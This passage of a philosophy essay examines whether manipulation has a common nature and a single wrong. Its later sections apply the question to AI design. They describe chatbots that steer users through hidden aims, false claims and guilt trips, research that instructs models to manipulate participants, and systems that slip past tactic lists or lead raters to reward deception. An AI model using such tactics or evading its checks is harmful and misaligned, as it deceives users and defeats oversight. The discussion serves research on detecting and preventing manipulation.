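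Comparing the two versions is more informative because it shows the effect of changing the campaign itself. Leaving out the reasons raised the average rating for indifference from 3.07 to 3.49, but the average rating for manipulation was almost the same, about 3.06 with reasons and 3.08 without. This is only weak evidence against Klenk's indifference account, because the study was small. With about fifty people per version and ratings this spread out, it would more likely than not have missed a rise in perceived manipulation as large as the rise in perceived indifference. Dekker also used a convenience sample of mostly well-educated people and did not include pressure among the possible determinants.

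### An experiment that could separate the positions

No published experiment seems to have varied trickery and pressure separately and asked people whether the result was manipulation. It wouldn't be difficult to run one. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to stay at home instead of going to a concert. In one version he simply asks her. In a second he falsely says the band is terrible live, in a third he truthfully warns her that he will sulk for a week, and in a fourth he does both. Participants would rate how manipulative he is from 0 to 10.

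The table gives invented averages for three simple patterns. The last column shows the effect of the two features together minus the sum of their separate effects.

| Pattern | Neither | Trickery only | Pressure only | Both | Difference from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −8 |
| The features add up | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Both features are required | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | +8 |

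A disjunctive account predicts the first row, and a simple cluster account predicts the second. The third would support the conjunctive theory, which hardly anyone holds.

However, averages can be misleading. An average of 5 for trickery might mean that everyone found the lie somewhat manipulative, or that half the participants rated it 1 and the other half rated it 9. In the second case, trickery is enough for some people and not for others. Suppose half the participants treat trickery as enough, half treat pressure as enough, and the two opinions are unrelated. Then a quarter will treat neither as enough. If this quarter rates the combination at 1 and everyone else rates it at 9, the average is 7, which looks as if the features partly add up, even though no participant judged them that way. Each participant should therefore judge all four versions.

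Unified accounts don't predict any one row. If the lie and the threat of sulking each lead Tonya to make a mistake, Noggle's mistake account predicts the first row, just as the disjunctive account does. To test one account against the other, researchers would have to keep the tactic the same and change the supposed common factor. They could tell people that Leo nagged Nora and Ben in the same words, that Nora gave in against her own judgement, and that Ben decided giving in about the phone was worth it for some peace. If the mistake account matches ordinary usage, people should say that Leo manipulated Nora but not Ben. To test Klenk's account, researchers could describe two marketers who put up the same accurate poster about a medicine, one to inform patients and the other only because the poster sells the medicine.

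If one factor explains people's judgements of manipulation, then once they know whether it is present, the kind of tactic, such as a lie or a threat, should make no further difference to those judgements. On a cluster account, the factor and the kind of tactic should both matter. It is better to test this by changing the story than by comparing ratings. If people who rate Leo as more indifferent also rate him as more manipulative, they may have decided first that he was manipulative and then thought worse of him in every other way.

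Even a clear result would leave some room for argument. If none of the tested factors explained the judgements, a defender of a unified account could say that researchers hadn't tested the right one. If "unfair" explained all the judgements, the experiment would still need to include robberies, library fines and honest bargaining to show whether people use unfairness to identify manipulation or just bad behaviour.

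### Inconsistent and mistaken usage

The narrow standard is hard to apply if people's judgements about cases are inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suggested in 2014 that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes treating an influence as manipulative because the influencer thinks the resulting mental state is faulty, and sometimes because it really is faulty.

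For example, suppose Janice's father, Mike, sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty about her trip. Someone might say that he therefore doesn't manipulate her. The same person might say that the racist principal does manipulate his student, although he sincerely thinks she ought to be afraid. An account that uses only the influencer's standard gets the principal wrong, and one that uses only an objective standard gets Mike wrong. Joining both standards with an "or" doesn't help, since Mike would then count as a manipulator.

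Some of this inconsistency may arise because researchers ask a single question about both the influencer and the target. People might think that Mike did not act manipulatively but that Janice was still the victim of manipulation, much as a driver can injure someone without driving carelessly. Researchers should ask about each separately. If the answers still conflict, no definition can match all of them, and even a philosopher who only wants to describe the concept will have to decide which judgements to give up.

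Usage can also be consistent but mistaken. Jongepier and Klenk question how much surveys of ordinary people can reveal about the nature of manipulation, especially if it is a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. Manipulators also benefit when other people have the wrong idea of what manipulation is. A man who sulks whenever his wife makes plans without him may convince her that this is just how sensitive people behave. If a researcher then asks her whether sulking is manipulative, she will sincerely say no. A company that makes its subscriptions exhausting to cancel would like its customers to think this is ordinary business. People can also apply the word too widely, as when a politician calls every opposing argument manipulation and his supporters may learn to do the same. A larger sample won't correct such mistakes if they are widespread.

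Researchers could ask only people who understand manipulation well, but to choose those people they would need some idea of what manipulation is. It would be safer to give everyone more facts about the case without suggesting what to call it. The wife might learn that her husband never sulks when it wouldn't change her plans. If she then changes her mind about whether he has been manipulating her, we learn that his reason for sulking matters to her concept of manipulation.

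## Whether the ethics of manipulation needs a common factor

People who say that someone manipulated them are usually complaining, but if manipulation is several things, it could be hard to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. If lying and nagging have nothing in common, the reason lying is wrong may not explain what is wrong with nagging. Klenk raises this worry against disjunctive accounts, referring to a discussion by Christian Coons and Michael Weber, the editors of *Manipulation: Theory and Practice* (2014). He argues that disjunctive accounts make it harder to give a single ethical and regulatory response to manipulation, which is what regulators and ethicists usually propose.

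### Two patients and one drug

Elena and Paul have the same illness, and their doctors want them to take the same drug, which causes lasting nerve damage in about one in fifty patients. Elena's doctor tells her it has no serious side effects, and she agrees to take it. Paul's doctor tells him the truth about the risk, and Paul says he would rather wait. Over the next three appointments, his doctor sighs, looks at the clock and remarks that it is hard to help people who won't help themselves. Paul still thinks waiting would be better for his health, but he will need this doctor for years, so he agrees.

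Both doctors seem to have manipulated their patients. But medical ethicists usually treat understanding and voluntariness as separate conditions of consent. Elena didn't understand what she was agreeing to. Paul did, but he may not have agreed freely enough. The remedies differ too. If a nurse tells Elena about the nerve damage and asks her again, her new answer will count. Telling Paul about it again won't help, because he needs someone else to ask him, or a believable assurance that refusing won't affect his care.

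Paul's consent may even be valid. Mandava and Millum thought that the woman with the flower gave valid consent, and Paul, like her, could have refused, though a sick man depends on his doctor much more than a passer-by depends on a stranger with a flower. If his consent is valid, Elena, unlike Paul, can say that she never agreed to run the risk.

So the patients' consent doesn't fail for the same reason. But the doctors may still have done the same kind of wrong, because a person can give valid consent and still have a good complaint about how someone obtained it. Either patient could resent that the doctor wanted their agreement and got it through something other than their own informed view of whether the drug was worth taking.

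### Klenk's appeal to supervenience

Klenk writes that when there are different grounds for calling an influence manipulation, "there have to be different ethical responses", and he says this is known as supervenience.

In ethics, supervenience is the principle that there is no moral difference without some other difference. If two acts are alike in every non-moral respect, including their circumstances, one can't be wrong and the other right. Let *N*(*x*) be everything non-moral about an act *x*, and *W*(*x*) its moral status. The principle is then:

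if *N*(*x*) = *N*(*y*), then *W*(*x*) = *W*(*y*)

Klenk's argument needs a different principle:

if *N*(*x*) ≠ *N*(*y*), then *W*(*x*) ≠ *W*(*y*)

This is equivalent to the converse of supervenience, and it doesn't follow from supervenience. An examiner who marks consistently must give identical answers the same mark, but she may also give the same mark to very different answers. Poisoning a man and shooting him differ in many ways, but both may be wrong because they kill him.

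Cass Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) holds that, on Kantian grounds, manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, since they all deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. Locking up a man's cigarettes is very unlike lying to him about what they cost. If those two acts can be wrong for similar reasons, so can trickery and pressure. In a companion chapter, *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein denies that manipulation has a single definition and finds many varieties of it, so his Kantian claim doesn't rest on a common definition.

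Klenk could defend the narrower claim that whatever makes an influence manipulative also makes it wrong. Elena's doctor would then have acted wrongly because he deceived her, and Paul's doctor because he pressured him. But this is a substantive view about manipulation that doesn't follow from supervenience. Someone who thinks that deceiving patients and pressuring them are wrong for the same deeper reason will reject it.

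We can still draw the weaker conclusion that if influences count as manipulation on several grounds, we can't assume they are wrong for the same reason. An explanation of what Elena's doctor did wrong may not apply to Paul's. Even if both did the same wrong, the practical responses may have to differ, just as poison and guns need different laws although poisoners and gunmen do the same wrong.

### One nature and one wrong

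A common factor wouldn't guarantee a uniform response either. On Klenk's theory, parents who turn putting on a coat into a race and fraudsters who pose as a child in trouble are both manipulators, but nobody would want a regulator to treat them alike.

Whether all manipulation has the same nature is therefore a separate question from whether wrongful manipulation is always wrong for the same reason, and philosophers have given every combination of answers.

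| | One wrong | No single wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **One nature** | Noggle: manipulation induces mistakes, and is bad because mistakes are bad | Klenk: manipulation is indifferent influence, which is sometimes harmless |
| **No single nature** | Mandava and Millum: three kinds of manipulation all disrespect autonomy | Ackerman's list, if each condition on it raises its own moral question |

Someone can accept that manipulation has a common factor and still think something else explains why it is wrong. In *Etica della manipolazione*, Galletti thinks that norm-based theories such as Noggle's capture what the types of manipulation have in common, but he explains why manipulation is presumptively wrong by the relation between the people involved.

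### Candidates for a single wrong

Harm, the most obvious candidate, leaves out manipulation that benefits its target. Elena's doctor will still have wronged her even if the drug cures her without damaging her nerves.

More philosophers have appealed to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this idea with a story in which Tonya autonomously decides to leave an abusive partner but is later tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better for him to find an honest way to help. A defender of the autonomy account can say that he undermined her autonomy temporarily but protected it in the long run, which would explain why his conduct was regrettable but justified.

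Sarah Buss objected more generally in 2005 that manipulators don't take away the target's choice and usually depend on the target to make one. She also argued that an autonomous person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply is to define autonomy more broadly, so that misinformation and pressure both reduce it. On that definition, Elena lost autonomy because she couldn't pursue her aim of avoiding dangerous drugs, and Paul did because he could pursue his only by accepting a downside. But having a false picture of one's options is a different problem from having worse options, and calling both losses of autonomy may only label the disjunction without identifying a common factor.

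Noggle makes the more specific claim that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Breaking someone's leg is wrong largely because broken legs are bad for people, and the badness of deciding wrongly could similarly explain why it is wrong to make people do so. This explanation fits Elena's case. It also fits Paul's if he gave in against his own judgement, as Nora did, but not if he reasoned like Ben and decided that ten years of his doctor's goodwill was worth a one-in-fifty risk. Yet his doctor seems to have treated him just as badly either way.

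Cohen has questioned whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain why manipulation is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people often experience manipulation as a violation. Suppose a husband tricks his wife into choosing the restaurant he prefers, and the food is as good as anywhere else. Her mistake does her almost no harm, but if she learns that he does this every week, she may still be furious about being tricked. Noggle can correctly say that causing mistakes on purpose is worse than causing them by accident, but then much of the wrong comes from the husband's purpose and little from the badness of her mistakes.

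Renzo's theory explains her anger better. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes at length, he argues that manipulators exploit people's practical agency, their ability to act on reasons, rather than switching it off, so that it is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Kant held that we must not treat people merely as means to our ends, and Renzo thinks manipulation does this in a special way, because the manipulator uses the capacity that makes someone a person. The wife chose by thinking about where they would both enjoy eating, and her husband used that thinking to get the dinner he wanted. Renzo says the same about manipulation for the target's benefit. If Irving tricks Tonya into staying away from her partner, he makes her happiness his end, but he still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether to pursue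 it.

Paul's doctor also used Paul's agency, since he gave Paul a new reason to take the drug and relied on him to respond to it. But an employer who offers a wage does the same. In Renzo's theory, manipulators also try to make people fall short in responding to their reasons, and if Paul gave the doctor's displeasure the weight it deserved, he didn't fall short. Renzo could reply that a doctor's displeasure is the wrong kind of reason for taking a drug. This seems right, but what doctors owe their patients explains it. A friend's displeasure, by contrast, may be a good reason for going to her wedding.

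That suggests looking for the wrong of manipulation in the relationship between the two people, as Galletti does. Greenspan had proposed in 2003 that immoral manipulation violates the terms of that relationship, and that these terms vary from one relationship to another. Doctors owe patients both the truth about risks and care that doesn't depend on the patient agreeing with them. Elena's doctor broke the first term and Paul's broke the second, whether or not Paul reasoned well. A used-car seller owes a customer less than a doctor owes a patient. This view handles pressure better than Noggle's or Renzo's does, but the wrong it identifies isn't unique to manipulation, since a doctor who reads out a patient's file at a party also violates the terms of their relationship.

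### Wrong only because of other rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights", a position she calls the Reductive View. The other rights are rights against interference. Her summary of the article, reproduced on the German site Soziopolis, adds that they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously, even if people have them because they can act autonomously.

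Gibert's main evidence is a set of cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024) describes several of them in an unpublished reply, *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player gets an opponent to take bad risks by taunting him for playing it safe. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. According to Gibert, these people don't even commit a pro tanto wrong, one that other considerations outweigh, and they owe nobody an apology. If she is right, making someone reason badly isn't wrong in itself.

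Her view suits a disjunctivist, since the two cases can involve different rights and need nothing else in common. Elena has a right to hear about serious risks, and Paul arguably has a right to treatment that doesn't depend on pleasing his doctor.

However, every clearly wrongful case must then infringe some right, and we need independent grounds for thinking that the right exists. In Gibert's example, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will conclude, falsely, that Sue doesn't want him. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of these rights, and he doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while allowing manipulation. The second complaint seems too strong, because rules against misleading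 people needn't cover a basketball player's taunts, which may contain no false suggestion.

Pressure is harder for Gibert to account for. As Parmer quotes it, the Reductive View is about influence on someone's practical reasoning "though not by providing additional reasons". A doctor's displeasure is an additional reason, so on a literal reading the view doesn't apply to Paul. Gibert could treat Paul's case as a different wrong, closer to a threat. But when Irving sincerely warns Tonya that he will end their friendship, it isn't clear that he infringes any of her rights, since nobody has a right to another person's friendship. One would have to say either that his warning isn't wrong or that it is a vice but violates no right.

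### Wrong by default

Parmer argues that manipulation is wrong by default, meaning that an act can be wrong simply because it is manipulation. This view allows for exceptions, where something more important outweighs the wrong, and exemptions, where the wrong doesn't arise. The interrogator who plays on the terrorist's guilt might be an exception, and a magician's misdirection might be an exemption. Marcia Baron holds a similar view.

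Parmer answers the hostage-taker case by comparing manipulation to imprisonment. Locking people up is wrong by default, but the police owe the hostage-taker no apology for arresting him and locking him up, because he has forfeited his claim against it. He may have forfeited his claim against manipulation in the same way. As for the other cases, Parmer first questions Gibert's intuitions, since the ethics of such tactics in law, negotiation and sport is disputed. He then argues that even if the tactics are permissible, they may be so because of the conventions of competition, since contests run on those conventions produce shared knowledge, beauty or enjoyment.

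This works well for basketball. Rugby players push one another during a match, and nobody concludes from this that pushing a stranger in the street is wrong only because of some other right. It works less well for the saleswoman, whose customer came for a sweater and may not know that he has entered a contest. But many people would think that she took a small advantage of him, so Parmer can reasonably dispute the intuition in that case.

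Parmer also says that Gibert has to explain a widespread error. People treat "he manipulated me" as a complaint in itself, but on Gibert's view it isn't one until they name another right that the manipulator violated. Gibert might reply that they are using shorthand. Changing a price isn't wrong in itself, but an angry customer who says "they changed the price" usually means that the shop changed it after he had agreed to buy. This reply is plausible for Elena, who could say at once that her doctor lied, but Tonya might have nothing to add to "he was manipulating me".

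Renzo has replied to Gibert separately, in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025). On his theory of why manipulation is wrong, Tom has a complaint against Molly even if he has no separate right not to be misled, because she used his own reasoning to keep him away from Sue. Gibert could accept a right against being used like this, but that right would come very close to a right against manipulation, and her view allows only *other* rights to explain the wrong. Parmer makes a related point, that we can't list our rights against interference without asking whether manipulation has some feature that wrongs its victims. If so, Gibert is too optimistic in hoping to avoid the debate about definitions.

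### Examining the feature behind the complaint

Barnhill avoids that debate without depending on a theory of rights, by examining whatever feature of an influence prompted the complaint. Her chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's volume suggests starting by asking whether the influence is covert or misleading, and whether it plays on a weakness or causes an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. Asking these questions about the two doctors soon reveals the lie in one case and the displeasure in the other.

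Her examples come from politics. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign sent undecided voters information about his positions on the issues each of them cared about most. Even if all of it was true, voters got a selective picture of the candidate, and theories of manipulation disagree about whether that is enough to make the messages manipulative. In 2018 Donald Trump's political team ran an advertisement that showed a caravan of Central American migrants alongside a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's 1996 account, the advertisement wasn't manipulative if its makers sincerely thought the fear it aroused was appropriate. We can ask whether voters needed a fuller picture of Obama, and whether the fear was warranted, without first settling what manipulation is.

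Barnhill also thinks that settling on a theory of manipulation first could do harm. If the best theory implied that open appeals to racial fear aren't manipulation, a philosopher might drop them from the inquiry, even though they were what people had complained about. She calls this "a kind of practical ethics malpractice". Some complaints aren't about the treatment of any individual. People who say that a foreign state manipulated an election may mean that it shouldn't have influenced the election at all, even with accurate information.

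Because this approach examines features one by one, it can miss a wrong that depends on their combination. Daphne gave good arguments at every stage as she led Gabby to option D, and neither her self-interest nor her silence about where she was leading Gabby would be very objectionable alone. Barnhill also grants that her questions need answers from moral and political philosophy. If those answers turn out to be the same for every feature, she will have identified a single wrong without assuming at the start that there was one.

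### Manipulation that wrongs nobody

Barnhill still treats the charge of manipulation as a warning that something may be amiss. Cohen thinks even this is too negative. He holds that manipulation isn't typically bad, and that it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as using non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go well. A host might do this by laughing a little too warmly at a shy guest's joke. Cohen adds that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting privacy, and so to respecting people.

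Cohen also concludes that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, on the grounds that no wrong-making feature is common to every case. This step needs care for much the same reason as Klenk's appeal to supervenience. Every case of manipulation could be wrong to some extent, some because of deception and others because of pressure, even if no single feature makes them all wrong.

If "pro tanto wrong" means wrong *because* it is manipulation, Cohen's argument is stronger, since a wrong that comes from the nature of manipulation should be present in every case of it. If it means only that every case has something wrong with it, he needs cases with no wrong-making feature, and the host's may be one. Those who think the host did nothing wrong can accept Cohen's conclusion or say that he didn't manipulate his guest. The choice depends on how widely the word "manipulation" applies, and Cohen applies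 it more widely than most people do when they complain of manipulation.

The disagreement matters most when someone complains. Suppose Paul tells his doctor, "You manipulated me." If manipulation is wrong by default, he has already made an accusation, and the doctor has to justify or excuse himself. On Gibert's view or Cohen's, Paul still has to say what was wrong with the manipulation. He could easily do so by saying that he was afraid of how refusing would affect his care.

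## Designing systems against manipulation without a shared core

Paul could say what was wrong after his doctor had manipulated him. The people who build a chatbot need some account of manipulation beforehand, because they have to decide in advance which replies it should avoid.

"Design for values" is an engineering approach that tries to turn an abstract value, such as trust or privacy, into requirements a developer can check. In his article on generative AI, Klenk treats non-manipulation as one such value. Designers decide what the value means, ask future users how they understand it, and then write and test requirements. They may repeat these stages as the requirements become more concrete.

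Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Designers with different definitions of manipulation would look for different faults in this remark. If they think of manipulation as hidden influence, they will ask whether the user knows that the assistant has read his purchase history, and notifying him might be enough. If they think of it as trickery, they will ask whether ordering one takeaway is shameful. If they think of it as pressure, they may forbid the assistant to make users feel bad for ignoring its advice, even when the advice is sound. On Klenk's indifference account, they would have to find out why the assistant shames users. If it does so only because an automatic test showed that shamed users order more salads, the remark is manipulative even if the shame is deserved.

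Even a single criterion can lead to different requirements. Klenk points out that "hidden influence" doesn't specify what has to be hidden. It could be the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message came about. On the last reading, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, including the correct answer to a sum.

### A broad definition for language agents

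Kenton and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wrote *Alignment of Language Agents* in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. They were concerned with systems such as GPT-3 that act only by producing text. On their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, and if the response results from any of three causes:

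- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the system has put pressure on the person by attaching a cost to ignoring what it says.

This definition is disjunctive, but all its cases share one condition, that the system benefits. Kenton and colleagues measure benefit by the system's own objective, so a higher reward in training counts. The condition separates manipulation from error, since a false answer that gains the system nothing is only a mistake. Designers can't prevent every mistake, but they can change what the system gains from. The definition doesn't require intent, because it is hard to say whether a language model has any.

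However, the benefit condition is not a common factor, because a system that earns rewards for helpful answers also benefits when it persuades someone with good evidence. Only the three causes distinguish such persuasion from manipulation.

The wording also leaves gaps. It covers only influence that works, so a guilt trip that the user ignores doesn't count, although a designer would want to know about it because the next user may give in. The pressure clause covers only costs that come from the system. Kenton and colleagues say it might be manipulative, for example, to suggest to someone that their friends would disapprove. If the friends really would disapprove, the cost comes from them, and when the person weighs that cost sensibly, the suggestion may not meet any of the three conditions.

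Kenton and colleagues nevertheless want a broad definition for safety reasons. They leave open whether manipulation is always wrong, and would rather know about each of these behaviours, even one that may benefit the user, before deciding whether to act on it. This is a reasonable policy for people looking for faults, since a designer can review only the replies that someone notices, and can still keep a suspicious one after examining it.

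Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition may also cover harmless entertainment, such as a sad story, a plot twist, or a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief. A system could avoid some of these false alarms by making clear that its output is entertainment, but they still consider it a drawback that the definition "may be too wide-ranging". Klenk adds that such a broad definition may burden designers with too many requirements. The safety argument depends on someone having time to review the results. A team that can review a hundred replies a day gains little from a definition that flags a thousand when most of those replies are harmless jokes.

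### Three kinds of fault and one total

Klenk raises practical objections to disjunctive definitions, which would apply even if the definitions classified every case correctly. Designers would have to specify, for every project, which kind of manipulation they are designing against. A remedy for one kind, such as a disclaimer to counter hidden influence, might not work against the others. And if a company called its product "non-manipulative", customers wouldn't know which kinds of manipulation it had addressed.

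Suppose a company sells subscriptions through a chatbot and reviews 1,000 of its conversations. In 30, the chatbot steers customers towards the premium plan without revealing that the company told it to. In another 20 it makes false claims, and in another 10 it tells customers who want to cancel that they are letting the team down. The company then adds a notice saying that the chatbot favours the premium plan.

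| Conversations with | Before the notice | After the notice | After the notice, if guilt trips double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden steers | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| False claims | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Guilt trips | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Any of these | 60 | 35 | 45 |

The notice reduces the total from 60 to 35, but customers who want to cancel are as likely to meet a guilt trip as before. If the company trains the assistant to maximise sales, and the assistant relies more on guilt trips once the hidden steers stop working, the number of guilt trips might double. The total would then be 45, and the company could truthfully say it had cut manipulation by a quarter. Even with 34 guilt trips, more than three times the original number, the total would be 59, slightly below the original 60.

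The disjunctivist can reply that the company should also publish the other three rows. They show that the notice worked against hidden steers but not guilt trips, so the engineers would know what to fix next. The company could also replace the label "non-manipulative" with "discloses its sales incentives". Having to specify which kind of manipulation a remedy addresses then seems more like good practice than a drawback of the definition. A company that accepted Noggle's or Klenk's account would also need the separate counts to know that its notice had no effect on guilt trips.

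Disclosure can work well against some manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from an AI agent that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk investments. After the agent's third reply, some participants, chosen at random, saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw tags on replies that used any of 17 tactics, and could click on a tagged reply to see which tactic it used and what hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less in the agent's direction than those of participants who saw no disclosures.

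However, the agent could use several tactics in one conversation, so the overall figure doesn't show whether disclosure protects people from flattery as well as from false authority. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier findings that disclosing an adviser's bias can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, so the subscription company's remedy for hidden influence could increase the pressure on its customers.

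The interface also goes beyond the researchers' own definition. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Once a user has read what the agent is trying to achieve, its later replies no longer fit this definition well, but the interface continues to tag them. This is sensible, because an appeal to guilt may work even on someone who knows its purpose. However, the reason for tagging it comes from the list of tactics rather than the definition.

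### Detecting manipulation from the words

Smith and colleagues knew which replies to tag because they had instructed the agent to choose its tactic before writing each reply. Someone checking another company's chatbot would usually have only the text. Klenk used the example "you promised to give it to me!" to argue that software can't reliably detect manipulation from the words alone, though it might detect hate speech that way.

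A pilot test by Smith and colleagues supports him. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies independently, and a language model then tried to label them from the text. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, two people who each tag half the replies would agree on about half of them by chance. If they agree on 70 percent, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The two researchers' κ with each other was between .352 and .486. The language model's κ with them was between .010 and .106, which is little better than chance.

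The researchers' disagreement is also a problem, because software can't learn the right answers from people who often disagree about them. Annotators on other projects have had similar trouble. For *CLAIM* (2025), Sheshanarayana and colleagues listed eleven manipulative techniques in courtroom dialogue. They tried labeling the dialogues with language models, found the results inadequate, and labeled them by hand.

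Khanna and colleagues also used a list of eleven techniques in *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). Their annotators generally found evasion and feigned innocence easier to identify than intimidation. Intimidation is hardly secret, but the words alone don't show how much power the speaker has, so a remark such as "Think carefully about this" may be a threat from an employer and ordinary advice from a friend. The annotators also warned that people who see too few innocent conversations may start to find manipulation everywhere.

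Software might still make good use of a list if it also had information about the speaker's incentives and the earlier conversation.

Developers could instead train a system on people's ratings of its replies. Kenton and colleagues note that this depends on raters who have not fallen for the manipulation, and suggest using raters from outside the conversation. Klenk is more doubtful, because people are not very good at spotting manipulation. He also imagines a system that persuades its users that deceiving them is legitimate persuasion, in which case their ratings would reward it for deceiving them.

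### What an honest assistant would have said

Klenk has suggested testing for indifference without a list of tactics. The test compares what the system said with what it would have said to this user, in this situation, if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between the two may be a sign of indifference.

Suppose a customer tells the subscription assistant that she wants to cancel, and it replies that the team will be heartbroken. An assistant trying to reveal reasons might have told her how to cancel, that she will lose her saved files after thirty days, and that there is a cheaper plan. Such a comparison would expose even a tactic that nobody had thought to list. Smith and colleagues use a similar idea to explain manipulation to users, with an interface that notes what a healthier version of the assistant would have done.

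The comparison is hard to use as a test, however, because two honest assistants will rarely use the same words. The checker has to compare the reasons they give, and someone must decide which reasons matter to the customer. A difference may also come from incompetence rather than manipulation, as when an assistant accidentally omits the saved files. If the same model writes both replies, it might leave out the cheaper plan each time, and the comparison would not reveal the omission.

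A match with the honest reply doesn't prove much either. An assistant trained only to retain customers might learn to mention the saved files because that keeps more customers than talk of heartbreak does. Its reply would then match the honest one, but on Klenk's account it would still be manipulative because the aim of revealing reasons doesn't explain it. So the test is better at finding bad replies than at finding indifference to revealing reasons. Many companies would be satisfied with that, since it is the replies that affect their customers.

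Steven Byrnes has broader doubts about finding a standard of comparison. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for what some AI safety researchers call a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful system looks for loopholes in it. Max Harms proposed comparing a person's values after dealing with an AI to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even true information can change what people want, so a system penalised for causing such changes would avoid giving good advice. Harms had offered this only as a stopgap and acknowledged that it would discourage helpful conversations.

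Another standard is what the person would eventually conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he has no idea how to train the kind of AI he works on to aim at something so abstract. He also rejects an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting, because explaining something difficult requires noticing where people are confused and planning how to correct their beliefs, which often changes their desires too.

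This last objection is not a problem for Klenk. He objects to indifference about reasons, not to caring about the result, and an AI that plans how to help someone understand is trying to reveal reasons. But a system could then steer people a good deal and still meet his standard, and a checker would have to distinguish a well-planned explanation from well-planned manipulation.

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no True Name, at least none that would help with his problem. He thinks people call someone manipulated when that person's action seems to come from someone else's free will, and that they wrongly imagine free will as having no prior causes. His suspicion may be too pessimistic. A patient can complain that her doctor lied to her about a drug without believing that her other choices are uncaused.

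His concern about loopholes is harder to answer, and it affects lists especially. A system trained to avoid certain tactics may turn to a similar tactic that nobody has forbidden. If the subscription company trains its assistant to stop using guilt trips, the assistant may start asking every customer five times whether they are sure. Reporting each tactic separately won't reveal this unless someone has thought to count repeated requests. So a disjunctive definition is safer for measuring a system than for training one. A common factor would be most useful for training, if designers could find one and detect it.

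### What developers and researchers measure

Google DeepMind uses both a single definition and a list. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. They note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models.

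Since nobody can directly observe a weakened capacity to reason, Akbulut and colleagues count eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- othering and maligning, which means presenting some people as alien or bad;
- making people doubt their environment;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

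The list omits flattery and threats to withdraw from the conversation, although Kenton and colleagues included both among their examples in 2021.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a model that was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate them and was not supposed to deceive them. The rest read one-sided information cards.

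Another language model checked the replies about public policy and found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of those from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of those from the other model. But the model instructed to manipulate often had no significantly greater effect on what people believed or did. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, while maligning people and casting doubt on the environment were associated with more.

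These correlations don't show that guilt fails to persuade, because the model may have used it with people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The correlations are still a good reason not to rely on a pooled rate. Appeals to guilt and fear were among the most frequent cues, so a developer who eliminated them would reduce the pooled rate considerably, perhaps without making the model any less influential. The researchers report each cue separately as well as the pooled rate, as a disjunctivist would recommend.

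Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, use something closer to a cluster concept. They look at how far an influence is hidden, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it targets a particular person. They say an action can be manipulation without having all the features in their scheme, and they ask separately whether the action is wrong. But they also describe the covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective as critical to manipulation, which makes hiddenness sound more like a requirement than one feature among several.

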